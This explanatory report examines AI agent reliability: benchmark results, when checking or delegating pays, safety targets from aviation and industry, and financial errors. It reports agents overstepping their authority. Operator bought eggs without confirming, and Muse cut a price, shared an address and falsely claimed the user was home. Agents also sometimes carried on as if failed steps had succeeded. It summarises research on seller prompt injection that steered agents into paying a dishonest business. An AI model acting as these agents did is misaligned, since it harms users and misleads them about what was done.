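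The tests needed repairs. Agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers, and many went straight to websites that had copied them. The team blocked both routes before producing the final results. It also found that agents had failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked the required software. Faulty answer keys can distort calibration scores, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the team removed the 24 flawed airline tasks, calibration scores rose.

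The headline finding that reliability lags behind accuracy partly reflects how the overall reliability score is calculated. On the leaderboard, success rates range from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The overall score is an average, and it has little room to rise because every agent scores at least 0.84 on robustness and even the weakest agent gets 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely by failing consistently. Predictability varies much more, from 0.43 to 0.84. The separate scores are therefore a better guide than the overall one, and they still support the narrower finding that outcome consistency has improved little. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeed more often than their predecessors on GAIA but are no more reliable.

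### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that reliability will follow if companies just keep making agents more capable, because two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. They agree that an agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from perfect.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running newer models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried each task 20 times. A program then checked the company's records, and an attempt failed if the agent had missed a required change or made an extra one.

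| Model | Average success | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 39% |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5.6-sol has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had more than twice as many tasks that it completed on every attempt. GPT-5.6-sol didn't always complete most of the tasks, and on those it succeeded about half the time. GPT-6 Astra was closer to the traveller's agent with fixed weaknesses, so its user could learn over time which jobs to give it. Someone who chose by average success would pick the wrong agent for unsupervised work.

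These results are more encouraging than Princeton's. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose by 12 percentage points, while the share of tasks completed every time roughly quadrupled. Reliability can evidently improve much faster than average success, which is a good reason to measure it separately. Still, Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, failed at least once on more than half of the tasks. Scores would probably be lower with real customers, because the simulated ones were patient, never changed their minds and didn't deliberately give false information.

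Li and colleagues also looked at why attempts failed. They attributed 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures to tool use, meaning that a lookup or an action didn't work and the agent didn't recover. Sometimes an agent carried on as if the step had succeeded. Princeton tested agents with milder faults, which may explain their near-perfect scores for handling them. The faults affected 20% of tool calls, but in the code outline in the paper, the test software automatically retries each failed call up to three times. If the software worked that way, only about 2% of calls ended in an error that the agent had to deal with. The faults were also mostly temporary, like timeouts. Retrying can fix a timeout, but it won't help if an airline's system rejects a date change because the fare doesn't allow it. The agent then has to find another plan or tell the traveller.

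Other recent tests find that agents often can't repeat their successes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* counts a business task as solved only if all five runs succeed. Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of the tasks by that standard, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.1%. Toloka sells AI evaluation, so it benefits from finding weaknesses, but its figures are close to those of Li and colleagues.

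Some agent failures recur when a task is repeated. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at data-analysis tasks, which it sorts into groups labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". If GPT-6 Astra got a "stop" task right once, it got it right all three times. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right all three times, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. Rerunning a task and comparing the answers is a sensible way to catch an erratic agent, but it would miss one that keeps making the same mistake.

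### Undoing mistakes and keeping track of them

All of these tests end when the agent stops, but what matters to the traveller with a hotel room in the wrong month happens afterwards. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps Princeton's four dimensions and adds two for systems that act on the world or keep a memory.

Recoverability is whether someone can detect a failure, stop it, and reverse or contain its effects. Engineers measure it by the average time to notice a fault, the average time to repair it, and how often attempts to undo an action succeed. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong month and detects the mistake within an hour, the hotel may still cancel for free, but if the traveller first finds out at the reception desk, the same mistake ruins the holiday. Two agents with the same success rate could differ greatly in recoverability.

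Governability is whether people can audit an agent's decisions and keep it within limits over time. It includes being able to trace where a piece of information went and delete it. For example, if a user asks a companion to forget a passport number, the companion may have already copied it into its notes for another trip, and deleting the original message wouldn't remove that copy. Memory makes this a bigger problem for companions than for chatbots that start each conversation afresh.

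Pan and colleagues stress that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system works, and evidence from the exact configuration the claim covers. When a company changes the model, the instructions or a tool, it should retest whatever the change affects. They also count an agent as successful when it detects that it lacks the information to act and stops or asks a person.

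A count of failures in everyday use doesn't give a failure rate unless someone also records how much the system did. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report each time a car leaves autonomous mode, and mileage figures are available alongside those reports. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 such events at four companies and found that the companies ranked differently by total events than by events per mile. For an agent, the equivalent of miles might be tasks or tool calls. When Muse gave its user's address to a stranger, people outside Meta couldn't tell whether this happened once in a thousand conversations with strangers or once in ten million.

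Muse's action log and access settings make it easier to govern, but they don't measure its reliability. Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have published how consistently its consumer agent completes the same request, how well the agent's confidence separates its good work from its bad, how often it breaks a user's rules, or how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. They also don't appear to publish how many tasks their agents attempt, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rates.

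## How reliable would an agent have to be for a given decision?

An agent that gets one purchase in fifty wrong may be reliable enough to order cat food, but that error rate would be unacceptable for setting insulin doses. The reliability a decision requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how likely someone is to catch it in time, and how well the person would have done without the agent. A user who can roughly estimate these three things can work out the minimum reliability needed.

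### When is a check worth making?

Let p be the probability that the agent gets a task wrong and L the loss if nobody catches the error. A check catches a fraction d of errors and costs c, including the user's time. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. The check prevents a fraction d of that, so it pays when

$$c < d \times p \times L$$

Suppose an agent gets 2% of purchases wrong and a check catches 80% of its errors. For a nonrefundable $2,000 trip, the check is worth up to 0.8 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $32. For a $15 order, it is worth up to $0.24. If users value their time at $30 an hour, the check is worth up to 64 minutes of their time for the trip and 29 seconds for the order.

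By the same formula, a user can stop checking when p falls below c / (d × L). A five-minute check of the trip costs $2.50 in time, so it is worth making unless the agent gets fewer than about one trip in 640 wrong. A one-minute check of the $15 order costs 50 cents and is worth making only if the agent gets more than about 4% of orders wrong. At 2%, the agent is reliable enough to place the order unchecked, but its error rate is about 13 times too high for the trip.

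This assumes that fixing an error takes no time or money once someone catches it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee using AI, and includes the cost of redoing the work and the chance that the employee also gets it wrong. It finds that a small change in ability can abruptly change how much checking is worthwhile. With the $15 order, for example, a one-minute check is worthwhile if the agent gets 4.3% of orders wrong, and only 0.86% end up wrong. If the agent improves to 4%, the check is no longer worthwhile, and 4% of orders end up wrong. The user is better off because the time saved is worth more than the extra errors cost. But anyone else who bears part of the cost of those errors, such as an employer or a shop that has to handle the returns, may be worse off with the better agent.

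When the stakes are very high, an imperfect check can become useless. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on a memory, verify it first, or not act. In the example here, passing the check lowers the probability of an error from 2% to about 0.4%. If not acting costs the user $60, then even after a successful check, acting is worse than not acting once the possible loss exceeds about $15,000. The user would then need a better check or should leave the task undone.

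### When does delegation beat doing it oneself?

People make mistakes too, so the agent's errors matter only to the extent that they exceed the user's own. If h is the probability that the user would get the task wrong, and G is the value of the time or quality gained, unchecked delegation pays when

$$G > (p - h) \times L$$

Suppose the user would get 1% of purchases wrong, and would need two hours to book the trip or five minutes to place the order. Adding the cost of time to the expected loss gives these totals:

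| | $2,000 trip | $15 order |
|---|---|---|
| Do it oneself | $80.00 | $2.65 |
| Delegate without checking | $40.00 | $0.30 |
| Delegate and check | $10.50 | $0.56 |

Delegating the trip without checking the booking is better than booking it by hand, because it saves $60 of time and adds only $20 of expected loss. Delegating the trip and checking the booking is better still, but checking the order costs more than it saves.

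The totals depend heavily on the 2% failure rate. In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, GPT-5.5 failed about 20% of the time. If each failure cost the traveller the full $2,000, unchecked delegation would cost $400 and checked delegation $82.50, slightly more than booking by hand. Many real failures would cost much less than the whole trip, but an agent with that failure rate would still be a poor choice for making nonrefundable bookings unchecked.

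### Where expected loss misleads

A 2% chance of losing $2,000 has the same expected loss as a certain $40 fee. A household with savings can treat the two as roughly equal. Someone who needs the $2,000 for next month's rent can't, because losing it might mean losing their home. The time saved on later bookings wouldn't help them with that.

Irreversible harm is even harder to fit into the formula, because the formula requires a value for L. For harms like an untreated stroke, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable probability of the harm than to let enough saved minutes outweigh the risk.

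An average can also hide a rare catastrophe. A one-in-5,000 chance of losing $200,000 has an expected loss of $40, the same as the 2% risk to the trip. A test of 500 bookings would miss the $200,000 failure about 90% of the time. This pattern may be realistic, since Pan and colleagues say most of agents' failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

The expected loss to one user doesn't show whether many users will suffer the same error at once. Customer support can probably cope with the 3,000 or so unrelated errors a week in the earlier example of 3 million Muse users. Now suppose the agent works perfectly except that, once in every 1,000 weeks, a faulty update makes it fail every task. The average is still 3,000 failures a week, but 3 million people all have a problem in the same week. Hotels can rebook one stranded family much more easily than thousands, and a company that has set aside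 money for 3,000 claims can't pay 3 million claims.

Having one AI check another is also less useful when both make the same errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model, Mistral Small, both agents failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but using one from a different company didn't reduce it significantly further.

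If an agent and its checker each failed on 2% of tasks with the same 90% overlap, both would fail on about 1.9% of tasks, compared with 0.04% if their failures were independent. Mistral Small is a small model, so the overlap may differ for the models behind consumer agents.

Adding a third agent and taking a majority vote doesn't remove the problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that even agents built on different models often share instructions, sources and training data, so one bad source can mislead all three. The software that combines their votes can also fail, and adding more agents won't fix that. A person who reviewed only the cases where the agents disagreed would miss the ones where they all gave the same wrong answer.

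### How errors add up over many steps

Booking a trip involves many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of getting them all right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 95%. To keep the failure rate for the whole trip at 2%, the agent could get only about one step in 2,500 wrong.

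*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic, because small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 690.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, and considers a model in which the agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of that time. On this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds or less. The paper calls its evidence for a constant risk merely suggestive.

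In practice, an agent's errors often depend on earlier ones. An agent that picks the wrong month for a trip may then choose flights, a hotel and insurance for that month. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step on long tasks fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs. Their average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on tasks about four times as long. This is a smaller drop than simple compounding would suggest, since 0.763 to the fourth power is only about 34%. The paper emphasises cases where performance fell faster than expected, such as Qwen3 30B, which completed 22.2% of long tasks, compared with the 33% predicted from its results on short tasks.

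*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains how related errors can sometimes help. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, at least one step fails in 19% of runs, and both fail in 1%. If the steps always fail together, both figures are 10%. This helps in a chain of steps, where any failure spoils the result, but it makes a backup useless, since a backup has to work when the main system fails.

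*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the idea that each step succeeds or fails independently, so that success rates multiply, as a useful starting assumption but not a proven law. It finds that long runs tend to end either fine or badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. In a model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), success on long runs depends mainly on how often an agent detects an error and recovers from it. Companies therefore need to test whole tasks, since multiplying the success rates of separate steps could greatly overestimate or underestimate an agent's reliability.

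### How much does a clean record prove?

Users may want to stop checking an agent after a long run of successes. To see how much such a record proves, suppose the agent's true failure rate is q. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

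$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes n tasks without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Someone whose agent has placed 100 grocery orders without a mistake can therefore conclude only that it fails less than about 3% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

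For the traveller to skip the five-minute check, the agent's failure rate had to be below one in 640, which would take about 1,900 trips without a failure to establish. Nobody travels that much, so personal experience can't justify skipping the check. A company with millions of users could collect enough trials quickly, but it would need to know which tasks had succeeded, and an agent's report that it has finished doesn't prove that they did.

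The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running the same 100 tasks 300 times each produces 30,000 results but provides little evidence about other tasks. A test that contains only refundable fares won't show how the agent handles a nonrefundable one. Pan and colleagues recommend deliberately testing difficult conditions, because random tests may rarely include them. This finds more faults, but the failure rate in such a test isn't the rate users would experience.

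If an update to the agent could affect every kind of task, the strictest approach would be to start counting trials again from zero. A company that released such an update every month would then need 30,000 new clean trials each month to keep supporting the one-in-10,000 claim.

### What do aviation and industrial safety require?

Other industries set reliability targets according to how bad a failure would be. For large passenger aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the following guidelines in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

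| Severity of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. It dates from the certification of Concorde, when British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted to keep accidents caused by system faults below one per 10 million hours. They assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 types of catastrophic system failure and divided the limit equally among them, which gave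 each type a limit of one per billion hours. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

Nobody could prove a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by testing alone. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Manufacturers instead combine analysis and testing with backup systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. That calculation holds only if no single fault can disable both, so the FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely.

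The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. The final draft of its first edition (IEC, 1997) set four safety integrity levels. For a system that must act only occasionally, the lowest level, SIL 1, allows a failure probability between one in 100 and one in ten each time it must act. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. For systems in continuous or frequent use, SIL 4 allows between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial equipment, gives the same bands for occasional use, which it defines as at most once a year.

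A failure probability of one in 100,000 is the lower end of the SIL 4 band, although Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as requiring a probability below that. The IEC doesn't allow claims of a lower probability for a single system because it considered one in 100,000 the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

These numbers don't transfer well to a home agent. Most household mistakes are far less serious than a plane crash, and a probability per flight hour isn't comparable to one per purchase. The IEC says that engineers can verify the targets numerically only for hardware failures, and must use judgment for design faults. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. When an agent misreads "the first week of May", its mistake is much more like a design fault or a crew error than a hardware failure.

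The methods behind the targets are more useful than the targets themselves. A company could sort an agent's possible errors by severity, require stronger evidence that the agent avoids the worse ones, and make sure that no single error could cause the worst outcome. It could also follow the FAA's practice of assessing how each modification affects the existing safety case. The assessment may show that the old analysis still applies or that new analysis is needed.

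The IEC's conditions for treating safeguards as independent would also help. The safeguards must work in completely different ways, use different technology, and share no parts or procedures whose failure could disable them all. A second copy of the same model falls far short of these conditions. A fixed spending limit enforced by the bank is much better, because it still works when the model misunderstands the request.

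### Is it enough to do better than people?

The fair comparison for an agent is the human baseline, meaning how well the user, or a professional the user could actually reach, does the same task. People also miss payments, book the wrong dates and forget doses of medicine. Many have no accountant or doctor to ask when they need one. Their realistic alternative to an agent may be a guess, and holding the agent to a near-perfect standard would leave them with more mistakes.

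An AI can help even if it is worse than the person using it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the person 75%. If the person catches 80% of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks with the usual 75% success, the combined success rate is

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.86$$

This is better than either manages alone, and the person has to redo only 28% of the tasks.

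But the person has to recognise the AI's errors. Someone who catches none of them would lower their success rate from 75% to 65% by delegating. People who can't reach a doctor have the most to gain from good medical advice, but they may also be the least able to tell when the advice is bad. Their lack of access is a strong argument for offering them an agent, but also a reason to require it to be more reliable than one a doctor supervises.

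An agent that does better on average can also cause new kinds of harm. Suppose someone has 100 bills a year, forgets five, and pays a $30 late fee for each, a total of $150. An agent forgets only one, but each time it pays a bill there is a one-in-10,000 chance that it sends $10,000 to the wrong account. Its expected cost is $30 in late fees plus $100 in misdirected payments, or $130. The agent costs less on average, but each year about one user in 100 loses $10,000 through a mistake they would probably never have made themselves.

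People can often plan around their own weaknesses, for example by setting reminders for bills they tend to forget. They have no experience with an agent's unusual mistakes, so they may not guard against one like a $10,000 payment to a stranger. Companies that compare agents with people should therefore report these new harms separately and set a limit on each. Otherwise, an agent that occasionally empties someone's account could still compare well overall because it remembers small bills.

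## What goes wrong when an AI agent handles money?

Unauthorised purchases are among the easiest money errors to notice, while poor bargains and bad financial advice can stay hidden for years. If an agent sends $10,000 to the wrong account, its user will probably see the mistake on the next bank statement, but the statement won't show that the agent paid $20 too much for a lamp.

### Purchases nobody authorised

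In 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. Operator was supposed to ask him to confirm any purchase, but it ordered a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking. Rabanser and colleagues cite the purchase as an example of an agent that seemed capable in its developer's assessments and then failed in use. OpenAI replaced Operator later that year.

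Operator had a clear rule and broke it. In a more recent case, the user and the company disagreed about what the rule was.

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes an experiment by Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto. In late September 2026, he let the AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He was selling a used keyboard for CA$15. Muse accepted an offer of $10 and arranged a pickup without telling him.

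The buyer arrived at about 9:15 that evening with his wife and daughter. At 9:27 Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*.

Robb had given Muse some of the permission it needed. According to the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, a prompt offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always", and he chose "Allow Always".

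| What Muse did | What Robb had permitted |
|---|---|
| Answered buyers without asking each time | He understood "Allow Always" to cover this |
| Accepted $10 for the keyboard | He expected Muse to ask him before accepting any offer |
| Gave the buyer his address | He had entered it as the pickup location but didn't expect Muse to send it to people who made offers |
| Said he was at home | He had only asked for replies that were "short, casual, and human" |

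David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, first said that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Meta later reviewed the case and found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb said he had learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address.

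Meta's finding about the address may be correct, but it doesn't settle whether permission to answer messages includes permission to cut the price by a third. The discount on the keyboard was only CA$5, and the sale fell through, but the same discount on a $1,500 laptop would be $500. Robb has said that the permission settings were partly to blame and that Meta plans to make the prompt clearer. That would help with the price, but the settings don't explain why Muse made up Robb's location.

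### Authorised purchases of the wrong thing

Sometimes an agent buys the wrong item after the user has clearly authorised a purchase. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, the user may then be stuck with the item, because banks tend to treat such a purchase as the customer's own.

Agents are good at following explicit shopping instructions. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products on a page. They told agents to stay within a budget or choose a certain colour or brand, and ran each task 50 times in each product category they used. The newest models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, made almost no errors.

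The agents' choices diverged when the instructions were only to find a good product for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular Fitbit in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25%. Any of these watches might be a reasonable buy, but the one a user gets after asking for "a good watch" depends partly on which company's model runs the agent. When Google replaced its preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the mix of products the model chose also changed substantially, so a user who repeats a request could receive a different product even if the same ones are still on sale.

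A cheap purchase that misses one requirement can be worse than an expensive one that meets them all. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built this into a simulated market at Microsoft. Agents for customers ordered meals or hired contractors, and dealt with other agents that represented the businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers calculated the customer's gain as

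$$U = V \times F - P$$

where V is what the customer would get from having the whole request met, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set V at twice the average price of the items.

If the average price of a meal is $20, the right meal is worth $40 to the customer (V). An agent that buys it for $22 gains the customer $18. If the customer wanted outdoor seating and the agent buys the same food for $16 at a restaurant without it, the meal counts as worth nothing and the customer loses $16. This all-or-nothing scoring is harsh for meals, since most people would get some pleasure from eating indoors, but it is about right for a traveller in a wheelchair who needs a step-free hotel.

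### Wrong amounts

An agent can also choose the right action and then get the amount wrong. In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, an AI judge checked each conversation for whether the agent got amounts right, verified the customer's identity, refused changes the customer wasn't authorised to make, and resisted attempts to talk it out of company policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of precise arithmetic during a transaction.

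Suppose the Lisbon couple move their flights to a later date. The new fare is $50 higher per person, and the airline charges each of them a $75 change fee. The correct total is 2 × ($50 + $75) = $250. An agent that applies the fee only once gets $175, which looks just as plausible in a message.

Most of the violations in these tests were of low or medium severity, and high-severity ones were rare. But a newer model's violations aren't necessarily mild. GPT-5.5's average severity of 0.6 is above the 0.5 for a medium violation, so some must have been high, which count as 1. If x is the share that were high and all the others were medium, then

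$$x + 0.5(1-x) = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.2$$

If some of the other violations were of low severity, the high-severity share would have to be larger. At least a fifth of the violations were therefore of high severity, which is roughly one conversation in 80. The test had only 26 tasks, so that could mean just one or two conversations, and they may not have involved money.

The agents in these tests also worked for the airline. Some of their mistakes would have favoured the customer, so the results don't show how much money a personal agent would lose for its user. Wrong amounts are relatively easy to catch because ordinary software can recalculate a change fee from the fare rules, but no simple program can check whether the couple will like their hotel.

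### Poor bargains

Allouah and colleagues tested whether agents would notice a better deal without being told to look for one. They showed the agents listings that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. Errors were much less common with a 10% discount.

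These mistakes cost very little. Missing a 1% discount on a $30 lamp wastes 30 cents, and many people would miss it too. Even newer models had more trouble with ratings. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.

The order of the products on the page had a larger effect. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each product category, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the choice, using a standard model in which the probability of choosing product j is

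$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{e^{U_1} + e^{U_2} + \cdots + e^{U_8}}$$

Here $U_j$ is a score that adds up the effects of the product's features. The page had two rows of four. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to the score compared with the bottom row. Compared with the fourth column, the first added 1.122, the second 0.019 and the third −0.013. If all eight products were identical, the chance of choosing the one at the top left would be

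$$\frac{e^{1.045+1.122}}{(e^{1.045}+1)(e^{1.122}+e^{0.019}+e^{-0.013}+1)} \approx 0.37$$

The product at the bottom right would have a 4% chance. Without any bias, each product would have a 12.5% chance. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 gives the top-left product 11% and the one to its right 27%, so no single position is best for every agent.

Choosing by position does no harm when the products are identical, but when they differ, an agent can pick a worse lamp at the top of the page over a better one at the bottom. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help significantly. Strong position effects also remained when the researchers gave the agents a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

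Agents in the Microsoft market had a similar weakness when offers arrived one after another. Bansal and colleagues found that they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, which did best on this measure when hiring contractors, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Taking the first offer does no harm when the offers are equal, but an agent that pays as soon as one arrives can't know whether the next would have been better. This gives businesses more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

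Agents got worse results when they saw more options. When the researchers increased the search results from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to start more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accept poor offers that arrived early.

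In this experiment, a traveller would have been better served by an agent with a list of three good matches than by one that had searched 100 hotels. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer ones generally made fewer basic shopping errors, but their position bias didn't decline as consistently. The Gemini update that changed which products the model chose also moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

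### Sellers who target the agent

Sellers can also exploit an agent deliberately. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put fake awards, fake reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Other businesses used prompt injection, which is text that an agent may mistake for an instruction.

The results varied widely between models. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but under the stronger form of prompt injection it sent a dishonest restaurant an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments. GPT-4o and two smaller models did much worse, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business.

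Some models therefore protect users much better than others, but users may not know which model their agent uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the model is safe from fraud, because the researchers chose their attacks in advance, while a real fraudster can keep rewriting a web page until the attack works.

Sellers can influence a shopping agent by editing a product's description, without fake reviews or hidden commands. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI working for a seller some sales data about competing products and asked it to improve one product's description. A single round of small edits significantly increased the product's share of purchases in 25% of the experiments. The average increase was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. A product that started with an equal one-eighth share would go from 12.5% of sales to between 15%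 and 18.5%.

The buyer would have trouble noticing this, because the agent bought a real product at the advertised price and could give sensible reasons for choosing it.

### Bad advice that the user carries out

When an AI gives financial advice, the user usually makes the transaction, so the bank sees an ordinary instruction from its customer and no agent's log contains an error. Rabanser and colleagues mention a chatbot run by New York City's government that gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow. An owner who trusted it would have had no failed payment or strange purchase to show that the advice was wrong.

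Financial advice can go wrong because of one missing fact. Suppose an American aged 45 asks an AI companion whether she can take $20,000 from a traditional retirement account to repair her roof and put it back later in the year. The companion says yes without mentioning the deadline. She can usually return the money without owing tax on it, but only within 60 days. If she returns it after six months, she may owe income tax on the whole amount and a 10% penalty. At a 22% tax rate, that comes to $6,400 ($4,400 in tax and a $2,000 penalty), and she may not find out until she does her taxes.

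In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people often left out important symptoms, and they may well leave out important financial details too. Someone who doesn't know that the type of account matters is unlikely to mention it. Sycophancy could make this worse, since people who ask whether they can afford a house often hope to hear yes.

The 60-day deadline is at least easy to look up. Investment advice is much harder to check, because good advice can lose money and bad advice can make it. Suppose following an AI's advice leaves an investor one percentage point a year worse off, on average, than buying a simple index fund. If the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of five points, the number of years needed to distinguish the poor advice from bad luck with 95% confidence is about

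$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 5}{1}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

No investor can wait that long. Advice on $100,000 would cost about $1,000 a year at first, and more as the savings grew. An agent's good record with groceries wouldn't help the investor judge its advice, because the investor can tell almost immediately whether a grocery order is right.

### What delegation can save

The same Microsoft market provides some evidence that agents can also save people money. Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules for choosing a business. Even when they had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models did better than picking at random from the businesses that sold the right items, and better than picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking the extras. When the researchers gave the models the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to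 the best possible result.

The agents did well because they could ask questions. A restaurant's listing may not mention free parking, and few people would contact several restaurants to find out before buying a $20 meal, but an agent can do it in seconds. The experiment didn't compare agents with people, so it can't show that an agent would do better than a person who was willing to contact the restaurants.

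An agent that is right only 80% of the time is good enough to cancel forgotten subscriptions, because its mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose it cancels ten $12-a-month subscriptions and is wrong about two, which the user restores with time and trouble worth $10 each. Each correct cancellation saves $144 a year, so the user still saves 8 × $144 − 2 × $10 = $1,132 in the first year.

An agent that cancels unused subscriptions is good enough only if it can identify which payments to keep. Home insurance, for example, is a regular payment for something the customer may not have used in years. If the agent cancels it and the house burns down, a new policy won't cover the loss.

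Late fees are simpler because an agent can prevent many of them by reminding the user that a bill is due. An agent that only sends reminders doesn't need access to the user's money, so it can't send any to the wrong account.

### Which mistakes can the user undo?

The size of a payment is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to delegate. A $1,940 hotel booking with free cancellation can be safer than a $200 transfer to a stranger.

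| Decision | What the user can do if it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Refundable hotel booking | Cancel before the deadline |
| Ordinary online order | Return it, perhaps paying for postage |
| Accepted offer for a used item | Back out before handing it over, and perhaps get a bad rating |
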